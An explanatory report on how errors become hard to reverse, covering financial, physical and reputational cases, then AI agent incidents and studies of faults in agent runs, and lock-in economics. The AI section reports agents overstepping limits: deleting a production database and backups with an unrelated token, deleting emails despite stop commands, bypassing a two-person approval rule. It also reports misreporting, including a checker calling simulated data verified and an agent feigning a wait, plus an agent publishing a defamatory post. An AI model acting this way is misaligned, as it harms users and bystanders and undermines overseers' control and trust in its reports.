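Homeowners could choose which offers to accept. An owner who knows the cellar is damp will accept a price that assumes it is dry, while the owner of an undervalued house will look for another buyer. So even if the software's estimates were too high as often as they were too low, the high ones were more likely to lead to purchases.

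News that Zillow had paused new offers on homes came out on 17 October 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), and on 2 November the company decided to close its home-buying business. RISMedia (2021) reported that Zillow then held about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200. The pause did not cancel those contracts, and some of the sellers had probably already committed to buying another home.

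Zillow (2021) wrote off about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it later expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it would buy in the last three months of the year. A large part of the loss therefore came from purchases that Zillow completed just before or while it shut the business down. The two amounts total about $550 million, or roughly $30,000 for each of the 18,000 homes.

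Zillow tried to sell its homes in bulk, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it was offering about 7,000 of them to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion. Even so, it began 2022 with 10,000 homes and needed the rest of the year to sell them all (Zillow, 2023). It also cut about 2,000 of its 8,000 jobs. Knight could sell millions of shares in a day because one share is the same as any other. Each house needs its own repairs, inspection and buyer, and Zillow was already short of capacity to renovate and resell homes before it decided to stop. Until a house sells, its owner keeps paying for taxes, upkeep and interest.

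### A grid that failed in seconds

In a power grid, machines can do damage in seconds that people need hours to repair. High voltage can wreck electrical equipment, so power stations, wind farms and solar plants disconnect automatically when the voltage passes a set level. While connected, many of them also help to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When one disconnects, the voltage rises for the others, and some of those may disconnect too.

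Spain's power grid failed on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by investigators for the association of European grid operators, gives the times of the failure, and Power Peak Digest gives the times of the recovery.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
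| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 15:30 | Eight separate areas of Spain have restarted on their own |
| 00:22 the next day | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back |
| 04:00 the next day | Spain's transmission grid is fully back |

The listed disconnections took 24 seconds, and Spain's recovery took about 15 and a half hours, over 2,300 times as long. Digital Substation gives the length of the cascade as about 90 seconds, which would still make the recovery over 600 times as long. The first three losses in the table totalled 2,010 megawatts, about 8 per cent of Spain's demand at the time, and the whole system was failing within seconds of the third.

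Both countries had systems that automatically cut off some customers when there was too little power. These systems worked as designed but could not stop a collapse that began with too much voltage. Spain's operators also had devices called shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, and about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time to do so.

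Earlier corrections had also left the grid less able to cope with the next problem. That morning, operators had calmed unstable swings in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. They had disconnected some of the reactors when the voltage was too low and had not reconnected them. Unlike Knight's removal of working code, these were sensible responses to the problems the operators could see. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the failure to a combination of many factors, not to the reactors alone.

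Restarting a grid takes more than reversing the steps that shut it down. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start without it. They build up a small area around each one, adding customers and generators in step so that supply always matches demand, then join the areas together. Some of the first attempts failed, and certain lines kept disconnecting.

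Restoring the power took hours because the physical work could not be done instantly, even though everyone wanted it back and help from neighbouring grids was available. Citibank's money could have come back in an afternoon if ten fund managers had agreed to send it, but the lenders refused.

More than 50 million people lost electricity in the blackout described in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Operators returned the grid to normal, which is as complete a restoration as a physical system is likely to get, but people did not get back the day's work or the frozen food they had lost.

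### Claims and corrections

A published claim is hard to take back because its author cannot directly change what readers already believe. A correction fully reverses the claim's effect only if every reader sees it, believes it, and stops relying on the original. Even when a court orders a publisher to print a correction, nobody has to read it.

Fewer people usually see a correction than saw the original claim, because the correction comes later, when many readers have moved on, and is often duller. People who repeated the claim may also not want to advertise their mistake. Suppose 10,000 people read and believe a false claim, 4,000 of them see the correction, and 3,000 of those accept it. Then 7,000 people still believe the claim, and 6,000 would still believe it even if everyone who saw the correction accepted it.

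Psychologists have mostly studied how corrections affect the people who see them. In an experiment Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction and still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Researchers call this the continued influence effect.

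*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of false claims. The remaining influence was small on average, with a correlation of 0.05, where zero would mean the correction had worked completely, and it was barely statistically significant. *Debunking* (2017), an earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues, covered 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a much larger remaining influence of roughly 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. Both found that some influence survives correction, but their estimates differ too much to support a single figure.

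Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim and when they gave a coherent account. They worked less well after a delay, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the claim had come from a credible source. The heater firm should therefore write to the retailers itself as soon as it can, give them the right number, and explain how the error happened.

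Those experiments showed participants the correction, so they cannot measure how many people would have missed it. Scientific publishing gives a better idea, because papers cite their sources and journals publicly retract papers they no longer stand behind. In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider collected 7,813 retracted papers in biomedicine and 169,434 citations to them. In the citing papers whose full text they had, they found 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of these, or 5.4 per cent, mentioned the retraction. Scientists generally went on citing the papers in the same way as before.

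Some of those authors may have finished writing before the retraction appeared, and a citation does not prove that anyone relied on the result. Citations to the older retracted papers also declined over time. But scientists are trained to check their sources and can look up a formal retraction notice. A company correcting a rumour has no such notice, and its audience is not trained to check for one.

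The heater firm is in a better position than either, because it has a list of the retailers who received its announcement and can write to all of them. Once the retailers tell their customers, the list no longer includes everyone who has heard the claim. The firm then has to rely on people it has never dealt with to pass on a correction, and each retelling of the claim adds to how often people have heard the wrong figure.

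A firm can also recover its money and still have a damaged reputation. Citibank got its money back, but by then the payment had become the talk of Wall Street, according to Bloomberg, and the bank had needed to explain to regulators how it could have happened.

### Comparing the three

A single mistake often involves all three kinds of action, and some become harder to reverse faster than others. The day after the heater firm's agents finish, the six deposits still total £72,000, and waiting until the afternoon to dispute them may make little difference. Meanwhile, the suppliers are cutting more metal every hour, and the retailers are repeating the announcement to their customers. The firm should therefore telephone the suppliers and write to the retailers before negotiating over the deposits, even though the deposits are the largest sum on the bill.

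| | Financial | Physical | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | The other side has a right to the money, or a reason to keep it | The repair takes time, labour and materials | The claim is in other people's memories and in copies |
| Whose consent is needed | The recipient's, unless a bank, exchange or court can overrule them | The owner's, and that of anyone with a contract | Each reader's |
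| How the cost changes with time | Jumps at finality, then changes with market prices and with what recipients do with the money | Rises as work continues, and jumps when someone uses up or destroys material | Rises as people repeat the claim |
| What can be restored | The sum of money, or an equivalent holding of shares | A working system, or an object that nobody has altered | The published text, and the beliefs of readers who accept the correction |
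| What can only be compensated | Trading losses, interest and legal costs | Cut metal, spoiled goods and lost working time | Lost sales, and decisions that people made because of the claim |
| What remains | Gains and losses of outsiders who traded at distorted prices | Injuries, and things that nobody can replace | Readers who never see the correction or do not believe it, and lasting distrust |

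## How far do AI agents' errors spread before they are stopped?

The damage from an AI agent's mistake can depend very little on how long the mistake took. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's main database in nine seconds, and the company did not get its data back for three days. Two months earlier, another agent published an attack on a stranger and kept running for six days, while its target tried to limit the damage by publishing a reply.

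Knight Capital lost money because ordinary software repeated a fixed function. An AI agent can choose an action nobody planned for, so its owner may not have prepared a way to stop or reverse it.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent came across a login credential that did not match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also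 allowed deletions.

The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so one command deleted both the database and the backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. That explanation may be wrong, since a model's account of its own reasons is not always accurate.

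By then, stopping the agent would not have helped. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

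Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, confirmed that PocketOS had all its data again. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The route the agent used had no such delay, and Railway has since added one.

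The deletion therefore looked irreversible for three days, but it was eventually reversed. The recovery did not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. Friday's database would also have lacked anything they had entered over the weekend, so someone presumably had to merge the two versions.

### Stop commands that had no effect

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had more warning than Crane but could not stop an AI agent remotely. In February 2026 Yue was trying out OpenClaw, free software that lets an agent run tasks from a person's own computer. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it began deleting messages when Yue connected a larger, real one. Yue repeatedly sent stop commands from a phone, then ran to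 the computer and shut the agent down there.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval during "context compaction". A language model can take in only so much text at once, so agent software condenses the earlier parts of a long session. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger this, in which case weeks of good behaviour there could not show how the agent would behave in the real one.

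A stop command typed into a chat is also more text for the model to respond to. Ending the program on the computer stops the agent whether or not the model follows its instructions. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent that nothing had worked until she did this.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox, and the database record mentions only an attempted deletion. It is unclear whether Yue got the messages back. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so the loss may have been temporary.

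In an older case, from early 2018, an Australian telecoms company began using an AI program to manage faults, hoping to cut its operating costs by more than a quarter. The program sent out far too many technicians, and software backups could not undo those visits or recover the technicians' time. The AI Incident Database records an allegation that the team in charge could not stop the program. A witness whose account it includes complained that the company had no off switch, much as Knight had no procedure for stopping its faulty program. The company kept the service going with a cruder bot and spent more than a year on repairs, at an alleged cost of about $11 million. The database does not name the company, and the figure seems to rest on this one witness, so it is only a rough guide.

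### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human contributor who understands it. The agent then published a 1,100-word post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched for personal information to use in the post and presented invented details as facts.

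Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public records. It worked for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. It posted an apology within the same 59 hours, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it in advance. When the agent reported that people were complaining, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, and its account became inactive only after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

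Shambaugh had spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a reply, and judged that it had worked "for now". But The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side. Commenters may not be typical of readers, but some people clearly believed or agreed with the agent. Shambaugh also asked GitHub, which hosts the code, not to delete the agent's account, because keeping a public record of the attack mattered more than removing the account.

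The dispute then led to another false publication. On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about it with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article two days later, and OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) records that the site dismissed a senior reporter. Shambaugh complained that the retraction was not specific enough, and that some readers wrongly took it to mean that the agent's attack had not happened as described.

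This incident comes closest to a commitment cascade. Each publication responded to an earlier one, and nobody could take any of them back from the people who had read them. But the reporter had not copied the made-up quotations from the agent's post. They were a new mistake, so correcting the post would not have corrected the article.

It is also uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that it acted alone, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that people had been behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. If the operator directed the attack, it was misuse rather than an agent's error, though Shambaugh would have had just as much trouble countering it.

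### How faults travel through failed runs

News reports usually begin when someone notices the damage, so researchers need a log of everything the agents did to find out where a mistake started. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) used such logs to study 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task such as answering a question or writing a program. They looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure.

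The fault entered at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run, and usually another two-thirds of the run passed before the failure showed. During that time, agents reused the mistaken belief or plan, often by writing it into a message that another agent then acted on.

In 68 runs (72 per cent), the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified.

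Agents sometimes responded to trouble, usually by trying again or making a new plan. They did this in 34 runs but did not fully remove the fault in any of them. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four runs, the fault had reached information that several agents shared.

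Some of these findings follow from how the researchers chose their cases. They looked only at failed runs, and only at faults whose consequences lasted until the end, so they excluded any fault the agents fully corrected. The study can't show how often agents correct their mistakes, though in a few of these runs they did repair one error before failing because of another.

Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much human annotators would agree with it. They did compare its annotations with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. In 59 per cent of these, Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the step that people had marked as decisive. The two need not match, because a decisive step can come later than the fault that led to it. Claude also labelled the fault in 70 of the 95 runs as one that an independent reviewer could have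 caught by reading the overlooked evidence, but nobody has rerun them with such a reviewer.

These faults stayed almost entirely inside the groups of agents. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so correcting the mistake would mostly have taken computing time. Wang and colleagues' example of an outside change comes from a different test, set in a simulated software company. An agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still renamed, and resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the name back.

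### Does one error cause the next?

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 successful and failed runs. They had labels for every step in the software engineering and computer use runs. A step counted as wrong if it changed something, was a bad choice given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The first two rows of the table are their results. The third follows from the second if streaks cut short by the end of a run are ignored.

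| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average streak of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |

A wrong step is thus 11 to 14 times as likely after another wrong step as after a correct one. One wrong step could cause the next. For example, an agent that deletes a file it needs will run into trouble whenever a later step uses that file. The same pattern would also appear if some parts of a task were harder than others.

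Suppose that no error ever causes another, and that an agent spends 92 per cent of its steps in easy stretches, where 1 per cent of steps are wrong, and 8 per cent in hard stretches, where half are wrong. If the stretches are long, a wrong step will follow a correct one 3.1 per cent of the time and another wrong one 40.8 per cent of the time. Those are almost exactly the figures for software engineering. In this example, a wrong step only indicates that the agent has probably reached a hard stretch. Differences between tasks, or between stronger and weaker models, could produce the same pattern. Annotators may also mark several steps as wrong when they all carry out one bad decision.

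Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a run to 39 per cent in the last, which fits the idea that errors cause errors. However, the later a mistake comes, the more earlier ones there are to blame for it, and two AI judges agreed only moderately well about which mistakes were new. Some errors surely do cause others, but these figures can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the task. Researchers could separate the two by copying a run at some point, inserting a wrong step into one copy, and comparing what happens next.

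If one error causes the next, fixing the first prevents many of the rest. If the errors occur together because the agent is on a hard part of the task, it may well make another mistake straight after the first is fixed, so someone should check its work more closely until that part is finished. Either way, a person who finds one wrong step has good reason to check the steps around it.

The step-by-step figures can also miss much of a mistake's effect. Annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible step based on an earlier mistake counted as correct. The lorry booking for the heater firm would have counted as correct, since the agent had a confirmed order. Annotators marked the last step correct in 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs. The 40.4 per cent figure therefore does not measure how many further actions each mistaken action prompts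 on average. It also describes only one agent's next step, while a mistake in a collective can prompt many actions by other agents.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task 72 per cent of the time in software engineering but only 19 per cent of the time in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because tests can expose programming errors and confirm repairs. That is plausible, though the tasks differed in other ways too. In about 43 per cent of all failed runs, the failure built up gradually with no single turning point, so someone trying to reverse it would have no one faulty action to start from.

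The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, of which 75 per cent were irreversible, and some were in runs that had passed their tests. In one of those runs, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find. This destroyed the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation.

### What incident collections leave out

Those 65 unsafe actions occurred in at most 2.6 per cent of the runs. That rate can be calculated because Rahman and colleagues' data include the runs in which nothing went wrong, which collections of incidents leave out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents, including boundary violations, in which an agent goes beyond what its user thought they had delegated. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without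 incident over the same period, so the 695 cases could reflect a high failure rate or a tiny one.

All 12 kinds of error occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent took the lead, but the two cases differed in how far the harm reached and whether anyone could undo it. In 2023 a journalist who disliked what Microsoft's Bing chatbot was writing could close the window. In 2025 a company founder learned only afterwards that a coding agent from the firm Replit had deleted a live database. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Many of the people affected had never used the agent.

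The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 database records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases. Other incidents never reach a database. Companies may keep quiet about their mistakes, and errors that someone fixes in five minutes rarely make the news. Reported incidents therefore probably make the typical error look harder to reverse than it is.

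Records can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although it is dated the day the data was restored. A researcher who relied on it would count a three-day loss as permanent.

Finally, most reported incidents involve a single agent. One program deleted PocketOS's database, one worked through Yue's inbox and one sent out the technicians. In the 95 multi-agent runs, faults passed from agent to agent but affected almost nothing outside the runs. Neither set of evidence covers a collective like the heater firm's, whose agents build on one another's actions while also paying suppliers and writing to retailers. To measure how errors spread in such a collective, a firm would have to record every task its agents carried out, including the successful ones, and which later actions relied on each.

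## When do early choices bind the agents that come later?

The heater firm's lorries depended on particular orders, so cancelling an order freed its lorry. Early choices can also bind agents that never relied on any particular earlier choice. If everyone drives on the left, a new driver who prefers the right will drive on the left too. Paying that driver alone to change sides would only cause an accident.

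Economists call it path dependence when early events influence which outcome a process reaches. Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it would take more money or effort than any single agent will spend. It can occur even when each agent makes the best choice available given what the others have done.

### Two technologies that gain value with use

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a market in which agents arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each agent keeps the technology it chooses, and each technology becomes more valuable as more agents adopt it, for instance because engineers learn how to improve it. Arthur published a well-known later version of the model in 1989.

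Suppose each new agent chooses between two technologies, A and B, and is equally likely to be either of two types. Before anyone has adopted either technology, one type values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. An agent that values the two equally chooses the one its type initially preferred.

At first every agent chooses its favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. If A gets 21 ahead, its lead is worth 2.1 points, more than the 2 points by which some agents prefer B. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. B wins in the same way if it gets 21 ahead. Arthur proves that one technology will eventually take over. With these numbers it takes 441 adopters on average, and the order in which they arrive decides the winner. If the first ten happen to prefer A, its chance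 of winning rises from 50 to 74 per cent.

Arthur's example can be extended to calculate the cost of reversing a lock-in, which he did not do. Suppose A has won, only agents who prefer B now arrive, and somebody pays each of them just enough to choose B. When A leads by 100, the lead is worth 10 points to an agent and the preference for B is worth 2, so the payment is 8. That agent's choice cuts the lead to 99, and the next payment is 7.9. Once the lead falls to 20, these agents choose B without payment. Reaching that point from a lead of 100 takes 80 agents and costs 324, while from a lead of 200 it takes 180 agents and costs 1,629. Doubling the lead from 100 to 200 therefore makes the reversal about five times as expensive, because there are more agents to pay and the average payment is higher.

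Those figures depend on newcomers being unusually helpful. If half of them still preferred A, paying every newcomer to choose B would cost 484 when A starts with a lead of 100. Stopping the payments once that lead had fallen to 20 would leave A with a 98 per cent chance of winning again. The payments also don't help the agents that already use A.

When A leads by 100, a subsidy of 5 points is too small to persuade anyone, and by the time another 50 agents have chosen A, the subsidy needed has risen to 13. Arthur concludes that a small subsidy cannot bring back a technology the market has excluded, but a large one can drive out the technology that won.

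### When the winner is worse

In that example neither technology is better for the group as a whole, so it does no harm if one wins. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduces another example from Arthur's 1989 article, in which the worse technology wins. All agents have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 points to the first adopter and gains 1 point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first agent chooses A, and so does everyone after it. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20 to the next agent, but B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it instead.

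Payments totalling 90 to the first twenty agents would have prevented this by bringing B level with A. Once 100 agents have adopted A, the next sixty need payments totalling 510 before newcomers will choose B unpaid. By then switching may not be worthwhile, even though starting with B would have been better. The first agents to adopt B get much less from it than they would have from A, and if each option's value keeps rising at its current rate, it takes 170 newcomers for the later gains to cancel those losses.

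Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that people would pass up such an opportunity. If someone owned B, through a patent for example, the owner could pay the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. With 100 adopters, B produces a total of 1,750 points and A produces 1,450, so B's owner could outbid A's. Their 1995 article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, gives B's total as 2,090, which seems to include ten adopters too many, but B's total is higher than A's either way. Agents who expected many others to follow might also choose B from the start.

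These are good reasons to expect fewer bad lock-ins among products that companies own and sell. They apply less well to a file format or habit that has developed among a firm's agents, since nobody owns it or would profit from replacing it. Liebowitz and Margolis are also less confident about law and government, where people often can't pay one another to change.

They also distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which make different claims about inefficiency. The examples in the last column are invented.

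| Degree | What happened | Is the outcome inefficient? | Example: a firm's agents all use one file format |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists and does no harm | No | The alternatives were no better |
| Second | The choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | No, given what people knew at the time | A later law requires data that the format cannot hold |
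| Third | People know of a better choice that is worth its cost, or knew of one at the time, and do not make it | Yes | Everyone would gain by switching together, but nobody arranges it |

Liebowitz and Margolis count the effort of arranging a switch as a real cost. If that cost exceeds the benefit of switching, the firm is right to keep its format, even if its staff regret the original choice. A second-degree outcome can be as costly to reverse as a third-degree one, so a high reversal cost is not evidence that anyone chose badly.

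### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to Christopher Sholes, a printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and used other layouts. One such layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words.

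Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers used QWERTY. Typists who had learned one layout found it hard to learn another, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply. So between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well, even though the original reason for the layout was disappearing.

David argues that the industry settled on the wrong system. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a different layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to it recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. That would make QWERTY a third-degree case, because people knew of a better layout that was well worth the cost of switching.

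In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was the worse layout. They later pointed out that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised the Navy study, and they judged that its design favoured his keyboard. Several other studies found that the Dvorak layout had little or no advantage.

According to David, employers didn't retrain their typists because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. But if the training paid for itself in ten working days, an employer would have profited even from a typist who left after a month. Large employers did not switch, which suggests that the benefit was smaller than the Navy study reported. Early events seem to have decided which layout people use, but there is little evidence that it is much worse than the alternatives.

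The first product on the market doesn't always win. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975. The rival VHS format reached American shops in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, mainly because it could record for four hours instead of two. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Hossain and Morgan tested for lock-in using laboratory markets and found no case of buyers staying with an inferior product. This is some evidence that harmful lock-in is rare, although buyers in a laboratory haven't spent years learning to use what they bought.

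### Lock-in inside an organisation

Organisations can get stuck in their methods even though a manager can order a whole department to change, which nobody could do to the world's typists. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) describes how this happens in three phases. At first, an organisation has many options, though its history already rules some out. Then a decision sets off a self-reinforcing process that narrows the options. Finally, the organisation keeps repeating one pattern even when a better one is available.

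Four effects can drive the middle phase. A rule saves more effort when more people follow it. Practices that fit together make one another more useful. People get better at what they repeat, and they adopt what they expect others to adopt. If the heater firm's ten agents all exchange orders in one layout, an eleventh will have to use it too. Staff will write their reports and checks to match, and each addition will make the layout harder to replace.

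Sydow and colleagues treat lock-in inside an organisation as a matter of degree, like a corridor in which people can still vary how they carry out the locked-in pattern. They distinguish it from sunk costs, which nearly every investment creates.

The heater firm's commitment cascade is closer to what the political scientist James Mahoney calls a reactive sequence, in which each event causes a different one. The orders led to deposits, lorries and an announcement, but none of this made the agents more likely to place another order, so the cascade is not path dependence by their definition. The firm can reverse it by dealing with those particular actions. To get out of a lock-in, the firm would have to change what its agents do next, and correcting every past order would not achieve that. A firm could face both problems at once if its agents keep committing it to suppliers who accept only one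 layout.

### Copying what others seem to know

Agents may also follow early choices because they treat those choices as evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models agents that decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent receives a private signal about which it is and sees what earlier agents chose, but not their signals. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent tosses a coin.

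Suppose each signal is right two times in three. The first agent follows its signal. The second makes the same choice if its own signal agrees, and otherwise tosses a coin. Both choose correctly if both signals are right (probability 4/9), or if only the first is right and the coin toss gives the same choice (1/9), for a total of 5/9. By the same reasoning, both choose wrongly with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

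Once the first two agents agree, the third copies them even if its own signal points the other way, and so does every later agent. This is called an information cascade. If a pair disagrees, the next pair starts afresh, with the same five-to-two odds of a right cascade over a wrong one. The probability that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

A thousand agents that copy one another do hardly better than a single agent acting on its own signal, which would be wrong 33 per cent of the time. If eleven agents shared their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 12 per cent of the time.

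These cascades break easily. When the first two agents agree, the odds are 5 to 2 that they are right. If the third agent's private signal is contrary, the odds halve to 5 to 4, so it still copies the first two. The thousandth agent faces the same odds, because the copied choices add no new information. But if someone publishes a contrary signal, no more reliable than the others, an agent whose own signal is also contrary faces odds of 5 to 8 and will follow its own signal. In Arthur's model, by contrast, every additional adopter makes the outcome harder to change.

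New evidence doesn't recover deposits the agents have already paid, though, and their choices may also have made the wrong option more valuable. Suppose that 100 agents adopt A because they wrongly believe it is better, and that each adoption adds 0.1 to its value, as in the earlier example. A single announcement might then convince every newcomer that B is better by 2 points, but they would still choose A because its lead adds 10 points. Reducing that lead to 20 agents, where the two options are equally attractive, would cost 324.

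Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each saw one privately drawn ball, heard the earlier guesses, and earned money for guessing correctly. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the theory predicted them. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (1999), Huck and Oechssler tested whether people weigh the evidence as the theory assumes. They found little sign that people do, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better. People who follow their own signal reveal it when they choose, so later participants have more to learn from.

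The model also assumes that the agents' signals are independent. Ten copies of one AI model that read the same forecast share a single signal. If that signal is wrong one time in three, all ten copies will be wrong together just as often, and none will have private evidence that could expose the mistake. The firm would have to get that evidence from another source, such as last year's sales.

### Conventions among AI agents

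Groups of AI agents can settle on shared habits that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list and scored points if the names matched. An agent could see only its own last few rounds, yet whole populations came to use a single name. Populations settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start.

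The researchers then added agents that always used the same name, different from the one the population had settled on. When this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched to its name. The size required varied widely between models and also depended on which name the population was already using. Because the models dated from 2024 or earlier and varied so much, a firm would need to test its own agents before relying on any figure.

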